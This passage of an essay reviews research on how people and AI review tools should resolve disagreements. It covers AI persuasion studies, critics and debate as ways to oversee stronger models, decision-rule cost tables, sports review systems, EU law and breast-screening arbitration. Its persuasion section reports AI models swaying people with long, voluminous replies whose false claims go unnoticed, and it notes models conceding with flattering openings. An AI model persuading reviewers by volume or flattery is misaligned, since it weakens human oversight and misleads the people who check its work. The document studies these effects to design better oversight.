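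### People who yield to wrong arguments

Reviewers can give in too, and current AI models argue well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after talking with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for them and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

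The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

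Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05).

#### How far this carries over to checking facts

These results apply only partly to reviewers. Participants gave opinions on policy questions, which have no answer to check against, and they had no item to inspect. A reviewer who doubts a claim about row counts can run the export. Expertise probably helps too, since the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this helps little in a review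 because the decision comes right after the argument.

Hackenburg's participants failed to notice false claims while reading, and this is the result most likely to carry over to reviewers. Some findings come with nothing the reviewer can run, and a reviewer who gets a dozen confident paragraphs about one of them is in much the same position as those participants. In the invented example, 1,803 of the 1,975 tool-only findings have no failing test.

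It therefore makes sense to limit the length of the tool's answer, although nobody has shown that this improves fact-checking. A limit seems to conflict with Lee's finding that models need long replies to correct themselves, but the model can work at length out of sight and then send the reviewer one claim and its evidence in about 50 words, with a link to the full working.

### Showing the arguments for both sides

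A reviewer who sees only the tool's argument has to come up with objections unaided. Researchers have tested whether it helps to have a critic raise them, mostly to find ways for people to supervise AI models that know more than their supervisors.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early example. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid by OpenAI to review code, but they reported some bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. CriticGPT is now two years old, so its rates are a poor guide to current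 tools, but the result supports having a person filter a critic's findings.

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Two experiments from 2024, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, produced different results, and Elasky and colleagues relate the difference to what the judge could see. Khan's debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, so each debater had a reason to bring out evidence that the other left out. When the judge in Kenton's experiments could see the whole problem, debate helped little or not at all.

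Elasky and colleagues returned to the case where the judge sees everything, which is closer to code review. Their critic was free to agree or disagree with the answer. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

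Pairs gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges did much less checking once they had a critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern resembles the omission errors of Skitka's students, who stopped watching the gauges when an aid was there to do it.

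Carro and colleagues had human judges choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The experimenters supplied no source material, so the judges could only weigh the arguments against each other.

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge could check | Result |
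|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Only what the debaters brought out of a hidden text | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker AI models | The whole problem, in the visible-information tasks | Little or no gain from debate |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | The whole problem and the proposed answer | A critic helped in three of five pairs |
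| Carro and colleagues | People | Nothing beyond the debate | Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Nothing beyond the debate | Mixed, with gains for some models and losses for others |

Part of the gain for people could be a return to chance, because the debate group began at 41%, below the 50% that guessing would achieve. However, people also improved after debate in an earlier experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after consultancy.

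These experiments support showing reviewers one independent critique beside a finding that has no test, but not staging a long debate. The critique should name something the reviewer can look up, such as a line of code or a passage in the documentation. Recording the reviewer's confidence afterwards is also worthwhile. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61% of all answers after a debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

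### Deliberation, and a log of every change

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the person and the AI discuss their differences and either can change position, whereas the judge in the debate experiments reads and then chooses. To predict whether a university would admit an applicant, participants first scored how much each part of the application, such as grades or test results, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. The AI then showed its own scores, pointed out the largest differences and invited the participant to discuss them.

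The study compared this system with a conventional AI that gave a recommendation and an explanation, and with people working alone. Ma and colleagues deliberately picked cases that were hard for both people and the AI, which was right on only half of them.

| Admissions study | Deliberation | Recommendation and explanation | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% | Between the two |
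| Wrong AI advice followed | 47% | 65% | – |
| Right AI advice not followed | 32% | 29% | – |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds | 23 seconds |

Deliberation beat the conventional AI, mainly because participants followed wrong advice less often. Its lead over people working alone was not statistically significant, and each decision took ten times as long. Relying less on an AI that is right half the time loses little accuracy, so the result might not hold for a more accurate AI. The 153 participants also judged only four cases each, and the applicants were invented.

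The rule by which the AI changed its mind deserves attention. If *A* is the AI's score for one part of the application, *H* the participant's score, *U* the AI's uncertainty and *S* the strength of the participant's argument (both from 0 to 1), then:

new AI score = ((1 − *U*)*A* + *SH*) / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission and the participant estimates that they subtract 5. If *U* and *S* are both 0.5, the AI moves to +4, halfway between them. A language model rated the strength of each argument on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, so a well-written false argument could move the AI as far as a true one. Compromise also makes little sense for most findings. For example, the export either loses rows or it does not, and a tool that moves halfway towards a mistaken reviewer becomes less accurate.

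Participants noticed when the AI changed its view and wanted reasons. Of the 48 who deliberated, 13 were unsure why or how the AI had updated its view, and 11 thought it changed too much. One could not tell whether the AI had responded to his argument or was programmed to move towards his view. Three said the unexplained changes made them doubt the AI's original opinions.

Teams can answer that question with a log that records, for each change of position, the old position, the new one, the confidence in each and the evidence that prompted the change. Ma and colleagues did not test such a log, so the case for it rests on what participants asked for and on the need to count capitulations later. The log should cover the reviewer's changes as well as the tool's.

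The log should take positions from a fixed field, not from the wording of a reply. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models Lee tested, opened 80% of its longer replies to general-knowledge questions with concessions such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. A log based on the first lines of those replies would have recorded many withdrawals that never happened.

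## Who has the final decision

If the reviewer and the tool still disagree after two rounds of evidence, the organisation needs a rule for what happens to the item. The organisation can follow the reviewer, the tool, or whichever has better grounds for confidence. It can block the item if either objects, or only if both do. It can also use different rules for different types of case. Another option is to send the item to arbitration, but that takes a third judge's time.

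### Four simple rules and what they cost

Four of these rules need only the two original judgements. To compare them in the invented example, we assume that missing a fault is 20 times as bad as flagging a sound item, and give each false alarm a penalty of 1.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Faults missed | Sound items flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides | 80% | 95% | 200 | 950 | 4,950 |
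| Tool decides | 85% | 90% | 150 | 1,900 | 4,900 |
| Either can block | 97% | 85.5% | 30 | 2,755 | 3,355 |
| Both must agree to block | 68% | 99.5% | 320 | 95 | 6,495 |

Letting either side block an item does the least harm overall here, even though it produces the most false alarms. The ranking of the rules depends on how harmful a miss is.

| Cost of a miss | Reviewer decides | Tool decides | Either can block | Both must agree | Cheapest |
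|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,950 | 2,650 | 2,905 | 1,695 | Both must agree |
| 9 | 2,750 | 3,250 | 3,025 | 2,975 | Reviewer decides |
| 20 | 4,950 | 4,900 | 3,355 | 6,495 | Either can block |
| 100 | 20,950 | 16,900 | 5,755 | 32,095 | Either can block |

The findings that only one side raised determine when the best rule changes. Reviewer-only findings contain 855 false alarms and 120 real faults, or about 7.1 false alarms per fault, so acting on them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 7.1 times as harmful as a false alarm. Tool-only findings contain about 10.6 false alarms per fault, so the threshold for acting on them is 10.6. Below 7.1, the team should act only when both sides object. Between 7.1 and 10.6, it should follow the reviewer, and above 10.6 it should let either side block. Letting the tool decide alone is never the best rule, because it acts on tool-only findings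 while ignoring reviewer-only findings, which have fewer false alarms per fault.

The same reasoning works for a single finding. If *p* is the chance that the finding is right and *c* is the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms, then acting on it pays when:

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

With *c* at 20, the threshold is 4.8%. People should therefore act on a finding that has a 9% chance of being right, although many would dismiss it.

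These totals assume that the reviewer's and the tool's errors are independent. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, close to the figure for the Strasbourg radiologists, both would miss 116 faults. Letting either side block would then cost 5,075, more than leaving the decision to the reviewer or the tool. But if their false alarms overlapped to the same degree, the rule would block fewer sound items, and the cost would be about 4,330. A team therefore needs to know how both kinds of error overlap before relying on this rule.

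### Following the more confident side

Giving the final decision to the more confident side can produce the wrong answer if confidence is judged by comparing two percentages directly. Suppose the reviewer clears an item and the tool flags it with a failing test. The reviewer's clearances are right 98.9% of the time, mainly because most items are sound. Tool-only findings with a failing test are right 79% of the time. The 79% is the relevant figure because it covers only items that the reviewer cleared and the tool flagged with a failing test, so this item probably is faulty.

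A team that followed the reviewer except on those 172 tested findings would miss 64 faults and flag 986 sound items. The total cost would be 2,266, about a third less than under the best of the four simple rules, because the team would treat the tool's strong findings differently from its weak ones.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues developed a general method for combining human and machine judgements. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same pictures and gave a probability for every category. The method used pictures with known answers to estimate how reliable each side's confidence was and how closely their judgements were correlated. It then combined the two judgements on new pictures.

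On the most distorted pictures, the combined answers were 63.6% accurate when the method ignored confidence. Accuracy was 68.6% with only the humans' confidence ratings, 70.7% with only the programs' probabilities, and 72.2% with both. It reached 74.8% when the method also corrected for the categories that the humans and the programs each tended to confuse.

Reviewers' "high" answers only had to be right more often than their "low" ones. They did not have to give accurate percentages, because the method learned from past cases how often each kind of answer was right. That is a modest requirement for reviewers, but the organisation has a harder job. It needs a supply of settled cases with trustworthy reference answers, and it has to repeat the calibration when the tool changes or a new kind of item arrives.

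Steyvers and colleagues found that a person paired with a program could beat two people even when the program was less accurate than the person, because the person's and the program's judgements were less correlated (about 0.4) than those of two people (about 0.7). But the mixed pair beat both human pairs and program pairs only when the person and the program had fairly similar accuracy. The programs were also much older and simpler than today's AI models. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models, taking confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is under the model. A team using a commercial tool may have only the confidence figure the tool displays, and should check that figure against past results before giving it any weight.

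### Deciding by type of case

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) describes learning to defer, in which the tool either decides an item itself or passes it to a person, depending on which is likely to do better. This method can work with one judgement per item, whereas confidence weighting needs two.

Suppose the tool has a 3% chance of being wrong about an item, the reviewer has a 2% chance, and an error costs 20. The expected loss is 0.6 if the tool decides and 0.4 if the reviewer does. Passing the item to the reviewer therefore saves 0.2, and is worthwhile only if the reviewer's time costs less than that. If the tool's real chance of error is 10%, its expected loss is 2.0. Passing the item on then saves 1.6, so it is worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs anything below 1.6, which is eight times the earlier limit.

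If a tool decides some items itself and sends the rest to reviewers, its confidence has to be accurate for each kind of item, since a good average can hide overconfidence on the hard ones. This method also needs an estimate of how well reviewers do on each kind of item, which changes as they get tired, gain experience or leave. Reviewers don't judge the items the tool keeps, so the organisation will see no disagreements on them, whatever the error rate. The simplest protection is to send reviewers a random sample of those items.

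A written list of case types can provide some of the same benefit without any training. For example, a team could let either the reviewer or the tool block changes to payment code, follow the reviewer on ordinary features, and hold up documentation changes only when both object. These rules follow from the cost table because the harm from a miss differs among the three types.

### Authority when there is no time to argue

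On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's onboard collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the system on the cargo plane told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their system. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

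The two onboard systems had coordinated their instructions, so the planes would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed them. The controller could not see those instructions. The rules and manuals of the time were also inconsistent about whether pilots should follow the onboard system or the controller.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation standards, ruled that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system even when it contradicts the air traffic controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an instruction from the system, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the danger has passed.

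The rule suits the situation because the crew has seconds to act and cannot weigh the evidence for each instruction. The system also has a narrow task and measures the other aircraft's position directly. Both crews have to act on the same source, so a fixed rule is safer than letting each crew judge which instruction is better.

Most review work is less urgent than aviation. A code change, for example, can wait while someone runs a test. A rule like aviation's makes sense where delay causes harm and a person can easily undo the tool's action. A monitoring program might halt a software release when errors suddenly rise, or quarantine a suspicious package before anyone installs it. A person can then decide whether to lift the block. The tool needs the authority to stop something immediately, but not to approve anything.

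### A tool with the last word on appeal

Baseball and tennis have tried another arrangement, in which a person makes the calls and a tool can overrule them if someone appeals. When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System, which uses cameras to check calls that players challenge. Under the rules in Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, each team starts with two challenges, and a team loses a challenge only when the system upholds the umpire's call.

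The league chose this arrangement after seven years of experiments. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that players and managers strongly preferred challenges to full automation in a 2024 survey. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% wanted human umpires alone and 23% wanted full automation.

According to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the automated system overturned 5,686 calls (54%). Players challenge only a few calls and choose those they think are wrong, so this rate is not the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

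#### How a limit on appeals changes behaviour

A team that makes a failed challenge can lose the chance to correct a more important call later. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) gives the example of Starling Marte, who took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone, but he did not challenge, and the inning ended.

If *p* is the chance that the call is wrong, *G* the value of reversing it and *V* the value of keeping the challenge for later, then a challenge is worthwhile when:

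*pG* > (1 − *p*)*V*

When reversing the call (*G*) is worth as much as keeping the challenge (*V*), the player needs to be more than 50% sure. When it is worth four times as much, 20% is enough. Walt Weiss, Atlanta's manager, told his players much the same: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have."

The season's results fit this reasoning. Players averaged about 1,005 challenges per inning over the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth, when there is usually little reason left to save a challenge, they made 1,366 and won 40%.

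A limit like this discourages careless appeals, but it also leaves mistakes uncorrected. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 8,447 of the season's challenges and found that players let many calls stand that the system would have overturned. A review team could reasonably limit appeals over minor findings, such as style comments, but it would be reckless to let a serious vulnerability through because someone had used up the week's appeals.

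#### Whose standard the tool applies

A workflow that gives a tool the final decision also adopts the tool's definition of a fault. Baseball's automated system can measure a pitch to a fraction of an inch, but people chose the strike zone it measures against. The rulebook describes the zone as a three-dimensional space, while the system uses a flat rectangle at the midpoint of home plate, with its top and bottom set as percentages of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues recount that versions closer to the rulebook produced calls that players found unfamiliar, so the league adjusted the zone to better match established practice.

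A review team makes a similar choice when it gives a tool authority over a coding standard or a content policy. The team should therefore name a person who can change the tool's rule, and let reviewers challenge the rule as well as individual findings.

#### How people change when a tool can overrule them

In 2026 the umpires' effective strike zone moved towards the automated one more than earlier trends would predict. After the system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their later calls near the same edge of the zone, but the effect did not consistently last into the next game. Lee and colleagues caution that the league changed its definition of the zone in the same year and that every umpire started under the new system at once. They adjusted for the new definition, but they still cannot isolate the effect of the possibility of a challenge.

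The evidence from tennis is stronger because Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, was already recording at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge an official's "in" or "out" call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 professional matches played before Hawk-Eye review was introduced in 2006 with 589 played under it.

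Officials began calling more close balls "in". For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

This may be because the two kinds of reversal have different consequences. If Hawk-Eye changes "in" to "out", the point is usually over. If it changes "out" to "in", the mistaken call has already stopped play, and the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which can start another argument. Officials seem to have shifted away from wrongly calling balls out, the mistake that was more awkward to correct.

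The change did not make them less accurate overall. On balls within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 points lower after adjustment, though the difference was not statistically significant. But on serves landing within 20 mm, errors rose by 7.3 points. The unadjusted counts below show the mix of errors and how few were corrected when players appealed.

| Mistakes per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | Initial calls under review | After corrections |
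|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Mistaken "out" | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Almog and colleagues also calculated that a planner who assumed officials would keep calling balls as before would have predicted 10.2 remaining mistakes per 100 balls. The actual number was 9.0. Officials' reactions therefore made the system look better than planned if both kinds of mistake matter equally, but worse if a mistaken "in" is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out".

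The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they had observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" calls was somewhat smaller and no longer statistically significant. But after Hawk-Eye publicly reversed a call, officials shifted their later calls in that match away from the kind of mistake it had corrected, which supports the explanation that they were reacting to review.

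Reviewers may react in the same way if the tool exposes only one kind of mistake. Suppose a team publicly lists the faults that its reviewer missed and the tool caught, and the reviewer responds by flagging more items. If the reviewer's specificity falls from 95% to 90%, the bell-curve model used for the tool's threshold gives a sensitivity of about 89%. When either the reviewer or the tool can block an item, missed faults fall from 30 to 17, but flagged sound items rise from 2,755 to 3,610. The total cost rises from 3,355 to about 3,950. A rule chosen using reviewers' old error rates may therefore perform differently once it is in force.

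### People who overrode a faulty tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the human had more authority than the tool. Workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk of later problems. If its score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, the program labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

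A technical fault sometimes made the program show the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done.

The workers did use the program. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they investigated more of the high-risk ones. They investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, up from 58%.

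They also corrected many of its errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The follow-up visits suggest these were good decisions. More than half of the investigated reports whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

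Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except in the top range. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Requiring a supervisor's approval did not stop overrides, but the study cannot show how many more there would have been without that requirement.

The study was retrospective, and most of the errors in the scores were small. It also mostly treated the corrected score as the reference answer, although that score is itself a prediction.

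De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard or read the original allegation and could look up the family's records directly, so they often had correct information when the program did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. New workers who have always worked with a score may not do as well. A reviewer with the authority to override a tool therefore also needs access to the original material and regular practice at judging it without the tool.

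### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output. Overseers must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

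The law sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum work.

Article 14 does not require the reviewer's first opinion to prevail. A company could probably let a high-risk system block a decision provisionally, as long as somebody could lift the block, but it probably could not make the system's verdict final. Ordinary code-review tools will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

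The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Who answers for an override

There is a good case for giving people the final decision. A person may have information that the tool cannot access, as the hotline workers did, and can notice when the tool fails in a way its makers did not foresee. People affected by a decision can also ask a person for reasons and hold that person to account.

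*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that most research shows that people are unreliable overseers of algorithms. A policy that assumes they are reliable gives an organisation a false sense of security about a bad tool. It also reduces the pressure on the vendor and the policymakers, because an official is supposed to catch the errors later.

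Overseers can sometimes catch serious errors, as in Allegheny County, but they can also easily fail to, as Skitka's students did. Even a reviewer who is usually right when overriding a tool may not improve on it. In the invented example, the reviewer is right in 1,925 of the 2,950 disagreements (65%), but if a miss costs 20, giving the reviewer the final decision costs 50 more than letting the tool decide alone.

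The reason is that the reviewer's two kinds of override have opposite effects.

| Reviewer's override | Right | Wrong | Effect on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a finding that the tool did not raise | 120 | 855 | Saves 1,545 |
| Dismisses a finding that only the tool raised | 1,805 | 170 | Adds 1,595 |

The findings reviewers add are worth more than the false alarms that come with them, but when reviewers dismiss the tool's findings, the faults they let through do more harm than the false alarms they avoid. A sensible rule would let reviewers add findings freely but require evidence before they dismiss one from the tool. Allegheny County's rule was similar in that workers needed approval to drop a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one.

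This does not fully answer Green, because a better override rule can still leave the reviewer blamed for other people's choices. Responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the error.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer dismissed a failing test without running it | The reviewer |
| The reviewer had a few seconds for an item that needed half an hour | The manager who set the workload |
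| The tool produced so many false alarms that nobody could check them | Whoever chose the tool and its threshold |
| The vendor knew about a type of error and kept quiet | The vendor |

The record of each decision has to include what the reviewer could see and how much time they had, as well as their name and verdict.

Organisations should also examine decisions to accept the tool's answer. If reviewers have to justify overriding the tool but never have to justify accepting its answer, agreeing is safer for them even when the tool is wrong. Almog and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings, which found that lenient recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. This may be because a recommendation protects the judge from criticism if the decision turns out badly.

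Appeals can shift blame as well. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) suggests that umpires may escape blame in a new way, because a team that has wasted its challenges can only blame itself for an uncorrected call. That may be fair in baseball, where the same team bears the loss, but when a review team lets a fault through, the loss often falls on a customer or patient who had no part in the decision.

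## When and how to call a third judgement

If a disagreement remains after two rounds of evidence, the team can settle it with a fixed rule or ask someone else to judge. A third judgement takes time, and the arbiter can be wrong too. In the invented example, only about one disagreement in ten concerns a real fault, so an arbiter's value depends on how well they can identify those cases.

### A procedure for arbitration

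Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but it should suit most review work.

1. The team picks an arbiter who has not judged the item and is at least as skilled as the reviewer.
2. The arbiter receives the item with a neutral question, and writes down an answer before seeing either side's position.
3. The arbiter then opens both sides' records, without names, and can revise the answer, noting the evidence that changed it.
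4. Before the decision becomes final, the arbiter learns which side is the tool and sees a short list of its known mistakes.
5. If the arbiter has not decided within a set time, the item goes to a specialist.
6. Until someone decides, the item stays blocked, unless the delay would do more harm than the suspected fault.

Suppose the reviewer and the tool still disagree about whether the spreadsheet export loses its last 100 rows. The neutral question could be "Does the export contain every order?" The arbiter would then know where to look but not which side holds which view. Without the question, the arbiter would have to review the whole code change and might never test the export.

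The arbiter has little reason to know the source of a finding at the start. In the invented example, 12.3% of reviewer-only findings and 8.6% of tool-only findings are right, so the source barely changes the odds, while loyalty to a colleague could strongly affect the verdict. But hiding the source to the end has a drawback, because the second readers in Strasbourg corrected more errors when they knew who had read first. The arbiter can instead learn the source, along with the list of known mistakes, after recording an independent answer.

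An item should stay blocked when the time limit expires, unless it is an urgent repair to a failing service. Otherwise, an overworked arbiter would approve changes by not getting to them. Keeping the item blocked applies the either-can-block rule, which does the least harm of the simple rules when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Discussion or an independent re-reading

If an arbiter judges without seeing the first two judgements and does not revise their answer, they cast the deciding vote among three independent judges. In a discussion, the judges see one another's reasons and can change their minds. This can bring out a fact only one of them knows, but it also exposes them to anchoring and to pressure from confident colleagues.

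Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, designed a form of discussion that limits this pressure. Their 36 experts, mostly certified sleep technologists, worked in panels of three. Each panel member first independently sorted every 30-second window of one patient's overnight recording into one of five sleep stages, such as REM. The panels were not unanimous on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows.

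The experts then took turns going back through all the disputed windows in the recording. Each saw the others' votes and reasons under pseudonyms and scored the windows again. To save a score, an expert had to cite at least one of 36 rules from the scoring guidelines and say how far the recording met its conditions. After three turns, one per expert, the panels still disagreed on 1,667 windows, or 37% of those in dispute.

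Schaekermann and colleagues had tried live discussion first, in person and then by video. The people who were most dominant or seemed most expert sometimes swayed the others, and jokes about one another's scoring were distracting. Getting several experts together at a set time was also impractical at scale. Taking turns solved the scheduling problem, but some experts disliked waiting for the person before them.

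In the live sessions, some experts disagreed because they had set up their screens differently, for example by scaling the signals differently, and they agreed once they changed the settings. Before calling an arbiter, a team should check that both sides had the same version of the item and the same information.

The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether a particular pattern was present in the recording. Disputes over slow brain waves were especially hard to settle. Disputes over patterns predicted failure to agree better than differences in the experts' experience or screen settings did. In such cases the guideline probably needs changing, and a fourth opinion will not help.

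The study has no reference answer and no group that re-read the windows independently, so it shows that the procedure produces agreement but not that the answers are correct. Other evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy is mixed. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study of eye photographs in which experts detected more disease through discussion than by majority vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, however, people were no more accurate after discussing a debate in small groups. A team could reasonably use a blind third reading when both sides have the same facts, and discussion when one side has a fact that the other lacks.

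### Arbitration in the NHS study

The most detailed evidence on arbitration between people and an AI comes from breast screening in England. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from two London centres to compare the original readings by two people with a workflow in which an AI made by Google replaced the second reader. At least one author is affiliated with Google.

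The analysis covered 45,602 women. Both workflows used the first reader's decision from the original records. Working in pairs, 22 readers then carried out 8,732 new arbitrations, 3,449 for the all-human workflow and 5,283 for the one with AI. One centre arbitrated only disagreements. The other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, even when both agreed.

Warren and colleagues followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to count both interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening about three years later.

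| NHS study, after arbitration | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Human readings before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations at centre 1 (disagreements only) | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations at centre 2 (all proposed recalls) | 2,558 | 3,125 |

The sensitivities look low because the original screening had not found 371 of the 723 cancers. The workflow with AI was noninferior, which here means that the study could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity or specificity. It halved the number of initial readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at centre 1 and 22% at centre 2.

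#### How much time the AI saved

Warren and colleagues assume an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading, and report savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Applying that assumption to their own counts gives smaller savings.

| Reader time, in single readings | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans: readings | 46,038 | 45,166 |
| Two humans: arbitrations × 5 | 4,455 | 12,790 |
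| Two humans: total | 50,493 | 57,956 |
| Human and AI: readings | 23,019 | 22,583 |
| Human and AI: arbitrations × 5 | 10,790 | 15,625 |
| Human and AI: total | 33,809 | 38,208 |
| Saving | 33% | 34% |

The published percentages appear to give the time saved as a share of the time spent on initial readings in the all-human workflow, leaving out its arbitrations. The AI could not process mammograms from another 4,354 women, such as those with breast implants. Two people would still have to read each of these, which lowers the saving for both centres together from 34% to about 31%, before counting any arbitrations of these mammograms.

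A saving of nearly a third is still large, and it does not depend much on the factor of five. The extra arbitrations would cancel the saving only if an arbitration took 18 times as long as a reading at centre 1, or about 40 times as long at centre 2. But arbitration may need more senior staff, so a centre could save time overall and still run short of arbiters.

#### What the arbiters overruled

Arbitration removed most of the apparent benefit of adding the AI, which was finding cancers years earlier. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Cancers found at the next screening followed the same pattern. The counts below combine the two groups of cancers and are calculated from the published percentages.

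| The 371 cancers found after the original screening | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one side | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

The AI workflow's lead shrank from 73 cancers to 10. Across all kinds of cancer, the arbiters overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls (74%), which spared many women unnecessary tests.

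Of the 93 cancers, 13 had been found by the original screening and 80 were found later. On its own, the AI had recalled about 105 of the later cancers, so the arbiters overruled roughly three-quarters of those correct recalls. They overruled about the same share of its false recalls, so for cancers that people had not seen at the time, arbitration hardly separated the AI's correct recalls from its false ones.

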